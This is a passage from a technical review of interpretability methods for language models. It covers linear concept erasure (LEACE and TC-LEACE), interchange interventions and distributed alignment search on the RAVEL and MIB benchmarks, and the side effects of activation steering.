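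LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readers. Suppose a token's vector is au + bv + c(ab)w, where a is tense and b is language, each coded as ±1. Erasing tense with LEACE removes the part along u and leaves bv + c(ab)w. A nonlinear layer can still recover the tense by multiplying the values along v and w, since b × ab = a. A linear probe can also recover it if trained and tested only on English, where b is constant.

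### What a model does after an erasure

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model relies on a feature by erasing it at one layer, running the remaining layers, and measuring how much the predictions get worse. Since almost any edit makes predictions somewhat worse, the researcher also removes random directions and compares the results.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with part of speech as the feature. They used 18 parts of speech, whose average vectors can differ along at most 17 directions, so LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses the feature. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest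 effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The random control removed 18 directions, which makes it a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP, because losing any 360 dimensions could do a lot of damage.

Linear probes predict part of speech most accurately from BERT's earlier layers, well before the layer where erasing it has the largest effect. Probe accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to where the model depends on the feature.

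Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech at every layer of several language models. They fitted the erasers in order, each on vectors that the earlier erasures had changed. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between dimensions raised it to 3.24. Using only the older method would have led a researcher to greatly overestimate how much the model relies on part of speech.

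Even the estimate from LEACE may be too high. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss reached 3.57 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits from guessing each token by its overall frequency. A model that had lost only part of speech should still do at least as well as those guesses, so the edits probably caused other damage. Erasing random directions for comparison can't reveal this damage, because they usually carry much less information about the text than the directions that separate nouns from verbs.

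### Erasing one of two correlated features

Some of the damage is unavoidable when the erased feature is correlated with another. Suppose tense and language have orthogonal directions u and v and don't interact, so that x = a u + b v, where a is tense and b is language. Suppose also that most past-tense sentences are English and most present-tense ones French, with a correlation of 0.8. The average past and present vectors then differ along u + 0.8v, because tense predicts language. LEACE subtracts a(u + 0.8v), which leaves (b − 0.8a)v.

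| Sentence | Share of the data | Reading along v before | Reading along v after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past English | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Present French | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |
| Present English | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Past French | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |

Erasing tense has cut the language signal to a fifth of its original strength in nine sentences out of ten. The past and present averages now match over the whole collection, but the erasure has not removed tense from sentences in the same language. An English sentence now reads 1.8 in the present and 0.2 in the past.

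He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no erasure can avoid both problems. Suppose a linear reading averages E for English sentences and F for French ones, whatever their tense. It then averages 0.9E + 0.1F over all past sentences and 0.1E + 0.9F over all present ones. Erasing tense requires these two averages to be equal, which is possible only if E = F, and then the reading carries no linear signal for language. So if erasure keeps any linear signal for language, some linear signal for tense must remain among sentences in the same language.

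He et al. propose TC-LEACE, which in this example would erase tense separately within each language. It removes the past–present difference among English sentences and the one among French sentences. Both differences lie along u here, so the result is b(v + 0.8u). The language keeps its full strength, and the best guess of the tense from the language replaces the tense itself. The method deliberately allows anyone who reads the language to still make that guess. If the vector also had an interaction term, the English and French differences would point in different directions, and the method would remove both.

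The researchers tested LEACE and TC-LEACE on an image model's vectors for 19,237 chest X-rays, using each method to erase the chest tube feature while trying to keep the collapsed lung feature. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They scored linear classifiers by how often a random positive image ranked above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. LEACE lowered the score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, but TC-LEACE lowered it only to 0.865. When they fitted and tested the erasers on the same images, a linear classifier could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis after LEACE (0.564 and 0.530 for the two diagnoses) but not after TC-LEACE (0.502 and 0.483).

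On new patients, however, linear readers detected the tube within a diagnosis about equally well after either erasure (0.606 and 0.624), partly because few images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. Nonlinear readers reached about 0.77 in both cases. In a second test, on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the conditional method helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly correlated, and its advantage across all pairs did not pass the planned significance test. These experiments used image models, but the proof applies to any vectors.

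*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a condition to LEACE so that the erased vectors keep their covariance with a feature the researcher wants to preserve. In the example, this multiplies the number b − 0.8a by a constant and changes the direction it lies along, but adds no information. He and colleagues point out that linear readers retrained on the result therefore make the same predictions as after LEACE. The condition could still matter inside a language model, whose later layers are not retrained and read the language feature from its old direction.

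A milder case is the set of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used to test LEACE, in which gender and profession are correlated. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors lowered a classifier's accuracy on profession from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap again, to 0.158. Information about gender that remained in the vectors of people in the same profession would explain the rise.

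Erasure does less damage when the data are balanced. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to erase language from vectors for summaries of Swiss court cases, then searched for the matching summary in another language. Each case appears in both languages, so a summary's language gives no information about its content. Erasure improved the search in every comparison except one, where the search was already perfect. The paper cautions that an eraser could still remove useful information without such a test detecting the loss.

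### Recombining the two parts of a vector

Correlation also makes it hard to check whether an erasure has removed the right subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu et al., 2023) illustrates this with a model that uses only two verb forms, the plural "walk" 30% of the time and the singular "goes" 70% of the time. Suppose grammatical number has its own axis, and a researcher deletes exactly that axis. The vector still encodes which verb it is, and the verb determines the number, so all 0.88 bits of information about number remain. A test that required zero bits would reject this correct erasure and accept only one that also deleted the verb.

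Guerner and colleagues use the same edit but evaluate it on different data. They split each vector into a concept part and a remainder, then combine the concept part from one context with the remainder from another, drawn independently. Remainders that favor "walk" now occur with singular and plural parts in the same proportions as any other remainder. The model's output layer converts each recombined vector into probabilities for the next word. If the next word's grammatical number still depends on the remainder, the remainder still contains some of the number feature. The method needs no probe, because it measures the information in the model's own predictions.

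They use four criteria, each with an ideal score of 1:

- Erasure: the remainder has no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the concept part has all of it.
- Containment: the concept part has no other information about the next word.
- Stability: the remainder keeps all other information about the next word.

The direction that LEACE found for the grammatical number of English verbs in GPT-2 Large scored 0.78 for erasure, 0.52 for encapsulation, 0.87 for containment and 1.00 for stability. Removing it did almost no harm to anything else, but the direction held only about half of the information about number. For grammatical gender in a French GPT-2, encapsulation was 0.34. Across all the models and concepts tested, including opinions about food and service in restaurant reviews, erasure averaged 0.64 and encapsulation 0.50. The researchers could not tell whether correlations had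 distorted LEACE's results or the models encode part of each concept nonlinearly.

They also set the concept part to a chosen value and checked which word the model produced. This controlled whether two models produced singular or plural English verbs, but it failed for French gender. Many of the recombined vectors are ones the model would never produce by itself, so its response to them may not reflect how it normally works.

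### Putting part of Tokyo into Paris

An interchange intervention makes one such combination on purpose. The model first processes "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher records its vector at "Tokyo". The model then processes "Paris is in the country of", and the researcher replaces part of the vector at "Paris" with the same part of Tokyo's:

new vector = x_Paris + QQᵀ(x_Tokyo − x_Paris)

The columns of Q are orthonormal vectors that span the chosen subspace, so QQᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in that subspace. If the subspace holds the country and nothing else, the model should now answer "Japan". The same edit in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

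Unlike erasure, a swap inserts a value the model has actually produced, but the whole vector may still be unlike any real one if the features interact. In the small model, swapping the part along u from present French into past English gives −u + v + cw. This is 2c away from the true vector for present English, −u + v − cw.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this procedure into a benchmark. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For example, each of the 3,552 cities has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. A method has to find a subspace for each attribute, and the benchmark scores the effects of swapping values in that subspace.

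- The cause score is the share of swaps that change the answer about the target attribute to the other entity's value.
- The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave answers about the other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes.
- The combined score is the average of the two.

An edit that did nothing would have a perfect isolation score and a cause score near zero, so its combined score would be about 50%. Replacing the whole vector should give a high cause score and an isolation score near zero, so its combined score should also be at most about 50%. So only combined scores clearly above 50% are evidence that a method has separated the two features.

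Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the subspace by gradient descent. It starts with random orthonormal vectors in Q, then repeatedly performs a swap and adjusts Q so that the model is more likely to give the answer the swap should produce. The model's weights stay fixed. Because this training optimizes only for the intended change, the subspace can also encode other attributes. When Huang and colleagues swapped the subspace that DAS had learned for continent, the time zone also changed in 62% of cases.

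The multi-task version also penalizes changes to the answers about other attributes. To find the country subspace, for example, it trains on prompts about the country, where the answer should become "Japan", and on prompts about the language, where the answer should stay "French". Swapping then affects only about 4% of the vector's dimensions, or roughly 160 of the 4,096 in Llama-2-7B.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

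Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that a subspace can pass such tests even if the model doesn't normally use it. Suppose the country varies along a direction t that later layers don't use, with Paris at −1 and Tokyo at +1. Another direction, d, would affect the model's answer but is dormant, meaning its value is always zero on ordinary text. Swapping the part along t doesn't change the output because later layers don't use it, and swapping the part along d has no effect because both cities have zero there.

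Swapping along the diagonal, (t + d)/√2, adds t + d to Paris's vector because the cities differ by 2 along t. Its value along t becomes 0, and its value along d becomes 1, which no ordinary input produces. The dormant direction d then changes the model's answer to "Japan". DAS can find this diagonal because its training rewards the change in the answer. If d affects only answers about the country, the isolation score is also perfect, even though the model usually computes the country elsewhere.

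In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the objection's definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would accept. A direction the model really uses may well include a component that later layers ignore. They attributed the illusions Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice to how Makelov's group trained and evaluated the subspaces.

A researcher can tell the two cases apart by removing the ignored component and repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves d, and the swap has no effect. If the model really uses the direction, the remaining component still varies with the country, and swapping it still changes the answer. This check is easiest where only one matrix takes the vector as input, as with the hidden activations of a feed-forward block, and harder in the residual stream, which many later layers use. Testing on new cities,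 as RAVEL does, is a weaker safeguard because the diagonal in the example works for every city whose country varies along t.

### From RAVEL to the 2025 benchmarks

In 2024, multi-task DAS had the best combined scores on RAVEL with Llama-2-7B, at 60.1% for entities it had not trained on and 65.6% for new prompts. Ordinary DAS scored 56.5% and 57.3%. Sparse autoencoder features scored 48.6% and 46.8%, a little below the score for making no edit. Principal components scored about 39%, no better than replacing the whole vector.

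*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) ran a version of the test on two newer models. Besides DAS, it used a method that learns a mask to select which units to swap. The units can be the vector's entries, its principal components or sparse autoencoder features. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best layer. Half of the prompts asked about the swapped attribute, so leaving the vector unchanged again scores about 50%, or somewhat more when two cities share a continent.

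| Method | Gemma-2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask on plain entries | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Mask on principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

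DAS did best in every column, which is unsurprising because it is the only method here that learns its directions from the correct answers, while the others choose among existing units. Autoencoder features were generally no better than plain entries, and they were worse for country, which was also the hardest attribute for DAS in both models.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) also used RAVEL in its comparison of more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, separated attributes best. Separation also improved when more than 400 features were active on a token, although researchers usually aim for 20 to 200. With fewer active features, one feature may have to combine several concepts.

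To set an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained multi-task DAS together with a mask, and it reached a combined score of 0.87. This is much higher than the scores in RAVEL and MIB, but the difference doesn't measure progress since 2024 because the tests were different. SAEBench used Nobel laureates as well as cities, and kept only the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model answered most accurately.

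### Are country and language separate features?

Huang and colleagues found that even multi-task DAS could not isolate country from language in Llama-2-7B, though it could isolate language from continent. The strong correlation between country and language across cities can't be the whole explanation, because multi-task DAS also could not isolate latitude and longitude from each other, and these were the least correlated of the city attributes the paper discusses. Huang and colleagues note that latitude and longitude have the same set of possible answers, so a swap may interfere with how the model produces such numbers.

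One possible reason for a failure to separate country from language is that the method missed a subspace that exists. Huang and colleagues looked only at the last token of each city's name, but a model can spread an attribute over several tokens. The choice of layer also matters, since the isolation score for the country subspace rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. However, all five supervised methods had difficulty separating the same pairs of attributes, which makes it less likely that a fault in one method explains the failure.

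Alternatively, the model may store the two attributes jointly, with an interaction term or in a shared subspace. In that case no linear swap can change one without affecting the other, and the low score reflects a real lack of independence.

Another possibility is that the model stores the country separately and derives the language from it in a later layer. Changing Paris's country to Japan should then also change its language to Japanese. The isolation score counts this as an error, even though the swap itself changed only the country. The reverse swap could help distinguish this case from joint storage, because if the model derives the language from the country, changing only the language should leave the country unchanged. Huang and colleagues report that swapping the subspace for either attribute also affected the other, which fits joint storage better than derivation in one direction.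 But they used ordinary DAS for that comparison, which is not trained to exclude the other attribute from its subspace.

Cities such as Geneva and Zurich offer a more direct test because they share a country but not a main language. The difference between their vectors should contain no information about country, so it could help locate a subspace for language. Such cities are rare, which is one reason the benchmark provides little evidence about each attribute separately.

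Swapping country or language tells us almost nothing about whether the model separates them if the test replaces the rotation with an unrestricted nonlinear map. In such a test, the map converts the token's vector into new coordinates, where the swap takes place, and the inverse map converts the result back. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, with no limit on the map and under fairly weak assumptions, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm. If every city has a distinct vector, for instance, the map can separate the features itself by identifying the city, looking up its country and language, and placing them in separate coordinates. After the swap, the inverse only has to return some vector that makes the model answer "Japan" to one prompt and "French" to the other. In their experiments, such maps achieved perfect scores even on language models with random, untrained weights.

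DAS avoids the problem by allowing only rotations, which are too restricted to build such a lookup table for thousands of cities. Training the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control, since success there would show that the map is too flexible. But a method that finds only linear subspaces can miss a feature that the model encodes in some other way. Mueller and colleagues looked for a subspace that holds the carried 1 in two-digit addition. DAS did no better than chance in Gemma-2, which may have no such feature or may encode it nonlinearly.

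## Steering one feature and measuring the others

Steering adds a fixed vector or raises one feature of a sparse autoencoder. Unlike a swap, it needs no second input, and it can push a feature further than any real text does. RAVEL's isolation score measures whether a swap leaves other features unchanged, but many steering experiments measure only the intended effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a score for the target at one steering strength doesn't show how much else has changed.

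### Four known concepts in every sentence

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues steered one concept at a time and measured all the others. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

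The concepts are independent by default. To correlate two of them, the researchers repeated sentences that combine, say, science with positive sentiment until the correlation reached a chosen value between 0 and 1. This changed the data for the probes and autoencoders but left the two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged.

The researchers trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder. ReLU penalises total feature activity, while Top-K keeps only the 128 most active features. SpADE activates a feature according to its distance from the vector, which suits concepts with irregular shapes. The sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between two sentences' vectors.

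When the researchers measured the features without steering them, the concepts looked well separated. Linear probes had the highest mean correlation coefficient until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. All four kinds of autoencoder scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features therefore tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes restricted to a few features generally improved little beyond about ten.

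From these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering would be selective. If steering failed, they expected it to be because one feature held too little of its concept, so raising it would have hardly any effect. The experiment contradicted this prediction.

### Independence and selectivity

The four concepts have 11 values between them. For each value, the researchers found the feature whose activation correlated most with it and set that activation to five times its maximum in the training data. They added back the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that the edit was the only change. They then used a linear probe on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of all 11 values changed.

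Let S_ij be the change in value j after steering the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ij|

independence of concept i = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ji|

Both sums leave out the other values of the same concept, because raising "science" should lower "news". Selectivity is high when steering a feature changes its own concept much more than the others. Independence is high when steering the features for other concepts barely changes that concept.

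Neither score has an upper limit, and a score of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the side effects combined. Suppose steering the science feature raises science by 4 and changes each of the seven values of the other concepts by 1. Its selectivity is then 4/7, or 0.57. If it changed everything equally, its selectivity would be 1/7, or 0.14. The scores fall as a study measures more concepts, so they aren't comparable between studies with different lists of concepts.

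The table gives the average scores that the researchers report for three kinds of autoencoder, at two levels of correlation in the training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
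| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The average selectivity scores all lie between 0.23 and 0.84, so the side effects together usually outweighed the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.29, they add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. Because this total is spread over seven to nine other values, the average side effect is 40% to 50% as large as the effect on the target. The best single features and concepts scored higher, up to 1.67. Stronger correlation in the training data had no consistent effect on selectivity, and in Gemma the Top-K scores rose. Correlated training data therefore can't be the main cause of the side effects.

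### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features interact. They steered two features in separate runs, added their effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both together. They tried strengths from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's maximum. The sum predicted the combined effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for both models and all three kinds of autoencoder.

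Steering effects can add up exactly without being selective. Suppose tense has the direction u = (1, 0), language has the overlapping direction v = (0.6, 0.8), and we read tense along u. Adding u raises the tense reading by 1. Adding v raises it by 0.6, so steering language also changes tense. Adding both raises it by 1.6, which is exactly the sum. Mueller and colleagues call features with additive effects disjoint and conclude that they operate in separate subspaces. The example does not support that conclusion, because the effects of u and v add up even though the directions overlap.

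Whenever the later computation is close to linear, additivity is what one should expect. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two vectors that steering adds, p the probe's weights, and J the matrix that describes how the final layer responds to small changes in an earlier one. Then

p·J(d₁ + d₂) = p·J d₁ + p·J d₂

whatever the directions and whatever J. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses the same approximation to explain side effects. Steering one feature moves another to the extent that the added vector lies along a direction the other feature is sensitive to.

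Additivity is nearly guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders because they work on the final layer, where the probe also reads, so no nonlinear step lies between the edit and the measurement. The other autoencoders work on the middle layer, and attention, rescaling and nonlinear units in the remaining half or so of the network could all break additivity, especially at five times a feature's maximum. An R² near 1 for these autoencoders is therefore an empirical finding about these two models, though a value of 0.98 still allows typical errors of 14% of the standard deviation of the effects.

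The test also can't detect an interaction term in the model's own encoding. In the small model of tense and language, steering adds the same tense vector to English and French sentences, even when the model's own shift between tenses differs by language. The effects of two fixed vectors on a linear readout always add, however large the interaction is.

Additivity could still let a researcher cancel a known side effect. Suppose one feature raises science by 4 and positive sentiment by 1, while another raises positive sentiment by 2 and science by 0.4. Adding the first and subtracting half of the second raises science by 3.8 and leaves sentiment unchanged. This is the same correction used for overlapping readers. It works only for concepts the researcher has measured, and Mueller and colleagues tested only positive steering strengths, so their results don't cover subtraction.

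### Why features that read cleanly have side effects

The correlational scores test an autoencoder's encoder, but steering uses its decoder directions. Costa and Tolooshams found that these directions can overlap even when the encoder separates the features cleanly. The features that detect a concept in the input may also differ from the ones that control it in the output. Arad and others (2025), cited by Mueller and colleagues, found that these two sets share hardly any features.

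They therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the probe's output. The intended effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Choosing features that detect a concept rather than control it explains some of the weak effects, but not the side effects.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to associate the concepts. Pythia and Gemma were trained on ordinary text, where news reports are often in the past tense. Steering toward news might therefore cause later layers to make the past tense more likely, much as a model might derive a city's language from its country. Balancing the grammar's sentences doesn't remove such associations from the language model. If these associations are the cause, the model may store domain and tense separately and connect them only when it makes a prediction.

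The probes could also account for part of the effect. Mueller and colleagues checked that each final-layer probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others, and concluded that the side effects probably came from the features. This check is too weak, because a probe that is at chance on language can still respond to language. With the overlapping directions, adding 5v raises the score of a tense probe along u by 3. A linear probe's score also keeps growing as the push gets stronger, even when the vector no longer resembles any produced by real text.

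The researchers give only a few examples of generated text. After steering toward science, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a girl born with a heart condition. When the autoencoder was trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the girl was also brave. These examples show that steering changes the text in roughly the intended way, but they are too few to show how often it also changes another concept.

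The study covers four categories in sentences from a simple grammar. Each edit changed a single feature, although about ten features carried most of a concept, so a gentler edit to several features might have been more selective. The best-supported finding is that clean scores for reading features did not predict selective steering, even in this simple setting.

### Right angles that do not last

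*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) calls two directions representationally independent if intervening on one does not change how the other is expressed across the layers. It reports that orthogonal directions can fail this test.

Changing one feature can change another even when their directions are orthogonal, because a later layer can connect them. Suppose that a token's vector is a u + b v, where u and v are orthogonal directions for tense and language, and that a later layer adds half of the tense coefficient along v. The vector becomes a u + (b + 0.5a) v. If a researcher removes the tense before this layer, the coefficient along v afterwards is b instead of b + 0.5a.

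The criterion is also limited to the vectors, and the model's output may stay the same if later layers don't respond to the change. Another limit is that it uses cosine similarity to measure how strongly a feature is expressed, and cosine similarity depends on the length of the whole vector. If a vector is just u + v, removing u raises its cosine with v from 0.71 to 1, although its component along v hasn't changed. This effect is much smaller in a real token vector, which has many other components.

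### Which side effects to expect

If geometry determined side effects, researchers could predict them from the angles between steering vectors. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* with 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and admitting uncertainty, in three open models. Each behaviour's steering vector was the difference between the average vectors for prompts that encourage it and prompts that suppress it. They generated about 128,000 answers per model at several steering strengths, and another language model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours.

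Steering one feature reliably changed the other in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Many of the side effects were versions of the same change, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance.

Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the side effects between two features can depend on which one is steered, while their similarity is the same either way. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

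Asymmetric steering effects are unsurprising when a feature is read along one vector and added along another. With the overlapping u and v, suppose the network reads tense along u and language with the corrected reader (0, 1.25). Adding v raises the tense reading by 0.6, while adding u leaves the language reading unchanged, even though the angle between u and v is the same in both cases.

Ong and colleagues predicted each side effect of steering with a separate probe for the affected behaviour. They fitted a linear map W from the steered layer to one a few layers later, using only unsteered answers. If vᵢ is the steering vector and rⱼ the weights of the probe for the affected behaviour, the predicted effect is rⱼ·Wvᵢ. The predicted sign was right for 68% to 78% of the strongest predicted effects, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The predicted ranking of side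 effects was only moderately accurate, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39.

The effects also grew almost linearly with steering strength. This is consistent with the additivity that Mueller and colleagues found but doesn't establish it, because an effect proportional to the product of two steering strengths would also grow linearly with either one when the other is fixed.

These results are weaker evidence about whether features are independent than the size of the experiment suggests. Thoroughness and concision conflict by definition, so no encoding could make them fully independent. The scores also depend on the language model used as the judge. A second model largely agreed with it, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of fifteen behaviours.

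Duan steered 300 autoencoder features in each of four models and counted how many features changed in a later layer. In GPT-2-small, features with close neighbours among the decoder directions had more side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M, geometry alone barely predicted the spread of side effects, and the best single predictor was how strongly a feature's direction acts on the output tokens. Close neighbours therefore help predict side effects in some models but not in all. Duan counts changes in another autoencoder's features, so the results also depend on how that autoencoder divides up the vector.

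### Related meanings

The distance between two concepts may predict the side effects of steering better than the angle between their steering vectors. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and had it rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or angry the story was from 0 to 10. They used these ratings to place six emotions on a map, and did the same for six themes, such as adventure. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The size of an effect correlated with the distance between the two concepts on the map, at r = 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for themes.

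Distance accounts for about 42% of the variation for emotions and 18% for themes. These figures may be too high because the calculation may have included each concept paired with itself. The p-value for themes, 0.01, is consistent with 36 pairs, which is the total for six concepts when self-pairs are included. Self-pairs have a distance of zero and usually the largest effects, so including them would make the relationship look stronger.

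Sadness and anger also go together in real stories, so a reader who thought a story sadder might reasonably think it angrier. A side effect between them therefore doesn't show that the model failed to separate two independent features. A third set, of six arbitrary concepts without a shared structure, is a better test. Steering these concepts produced smaller intended effects and larger side effects, so steering was not always selective even when concepts were unrelated in meaning.

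Bigelow and colleagues also compared two kinds of steering vector and found that adding a probe's weights had larger side effects than adding the difference between average vectors. This fits the earlier calculation, where adding the tense reader r also lowered the language reading. But the probe's weights also had a larger maximum effect on the target, so the comparison doesn't show which vector is more selective at equal strength. Adding the probe's weights at a single layer did little because later layers corrected the change, so the researchers had to add them at seven layers.

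*When Language Representations Interact* compared the directions for all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three models. Under the causal inner product, most directions for pairs with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, which suggests independence, and the remaining overlap reflected how similar the languages are. Yet the Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French texts from Spanish ones.

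This is evidence that the contrasts share information that can be read, but not that changing one language changes another. When the researchers added language directions to the vectors, the log-odds of the target words moved as expected, but control over the generated text was weak. The researchers warn that a filter built for English may partly carry over to Spanish or Portuguese, but they infer this from the geometry and did not measure it.

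### One number for many side effects

Benchmarks summarise side effects so that researchers can compare methods. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used 18 datasets and defined entanglement as

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

where the average covers every dataset outside the target. This measures how far the other scores moved in either direction, so an improvement counts as much as a loss. It doesn't show whether the change is broad or concentrated. If one of 16 datasets changes by 20 percentage points and the rest stay the same, the entanglement is 5 points, the same as when all 16 change by 5. Random variation between runs also raises it, because squared changes can't cancel.

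Steering models to contradict their source text less often also shifted their political answers, to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B. These opposite shifts suggest that side effects depend on the model and not only on the meaning of the two features. Steering against social bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, but it changed how often two of the models hallucinated. Scores on reasoning tests moved by less than 2 points on average.

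Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition is the cause. Their benchmark measures only the model's answers, so it can't show whether the features' directions overlap or whether later layers connect separate features. Its advantage over the probes in the grammar experiment is that it detects changes in the model's behaviour.

Side effects also depend on how strongly a researcher steers. *SteeringSafety* normally discards edits that change the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects in two Gemma-2 models and found that side effects generally grew with the effect on the target. No method of changing the activations beat a plain prompt on both target effect and side effects. This comparison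 is useful in practice, but a prompt can also change several features at once, so beating one wouldn't show that features are independent.

### Why the same push works on some inputs and not others

Steering can also fail to change its target reliably. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of yes-or-no questions about behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were further apart along the steering vector.

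An interaction term would produce the first of these patterns. In the small model, the English and French tense steps each have a cosine of 1/√(1 + c²) with their average, which is 0.89 at c = 0.5 and 0.71 at c = 1. Adding the average step therefore gives the wrong vector in both languages. But noise or poorly matched prompts can also reduce the agreement between differences taken from training examples, so low agreement does not prove an interaction.

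Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, trace the unreliability of steering to overlapping concepts. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) in a plane. A difference of (0.6, 0.8) between two vectors could come from the third concept alone or from a mixture of the other two, so a researcher can't tell from the difference which concepts changed. On this account, a researcher can estimate how far a steering vector deviates from the ideal direction for a given input, but not whether the deviation will help or hinder the target concept. Experiments on 100 concepts in several models were consistent with this account.

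The argument is strongest when many concepts change at once. When only a few change, the explanation with the fewest concepts is often right. Gao and colleagues also state that changing one of several overlapping concepts inevitably affects the others, but they don't account for the corrected readers and thresholds described earlier.

Both studies examine the effect on the target, not the side effects. But Braun found that different types of training prompt gave steering vectors that pointed in different directions and worked about equally well. Such vectors may still differ in what else they change. Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to invent fewer unsupported facts. Two methods improved the target by similar amounts, but one made the model contradict its source text less often, while the other made it do so more often.
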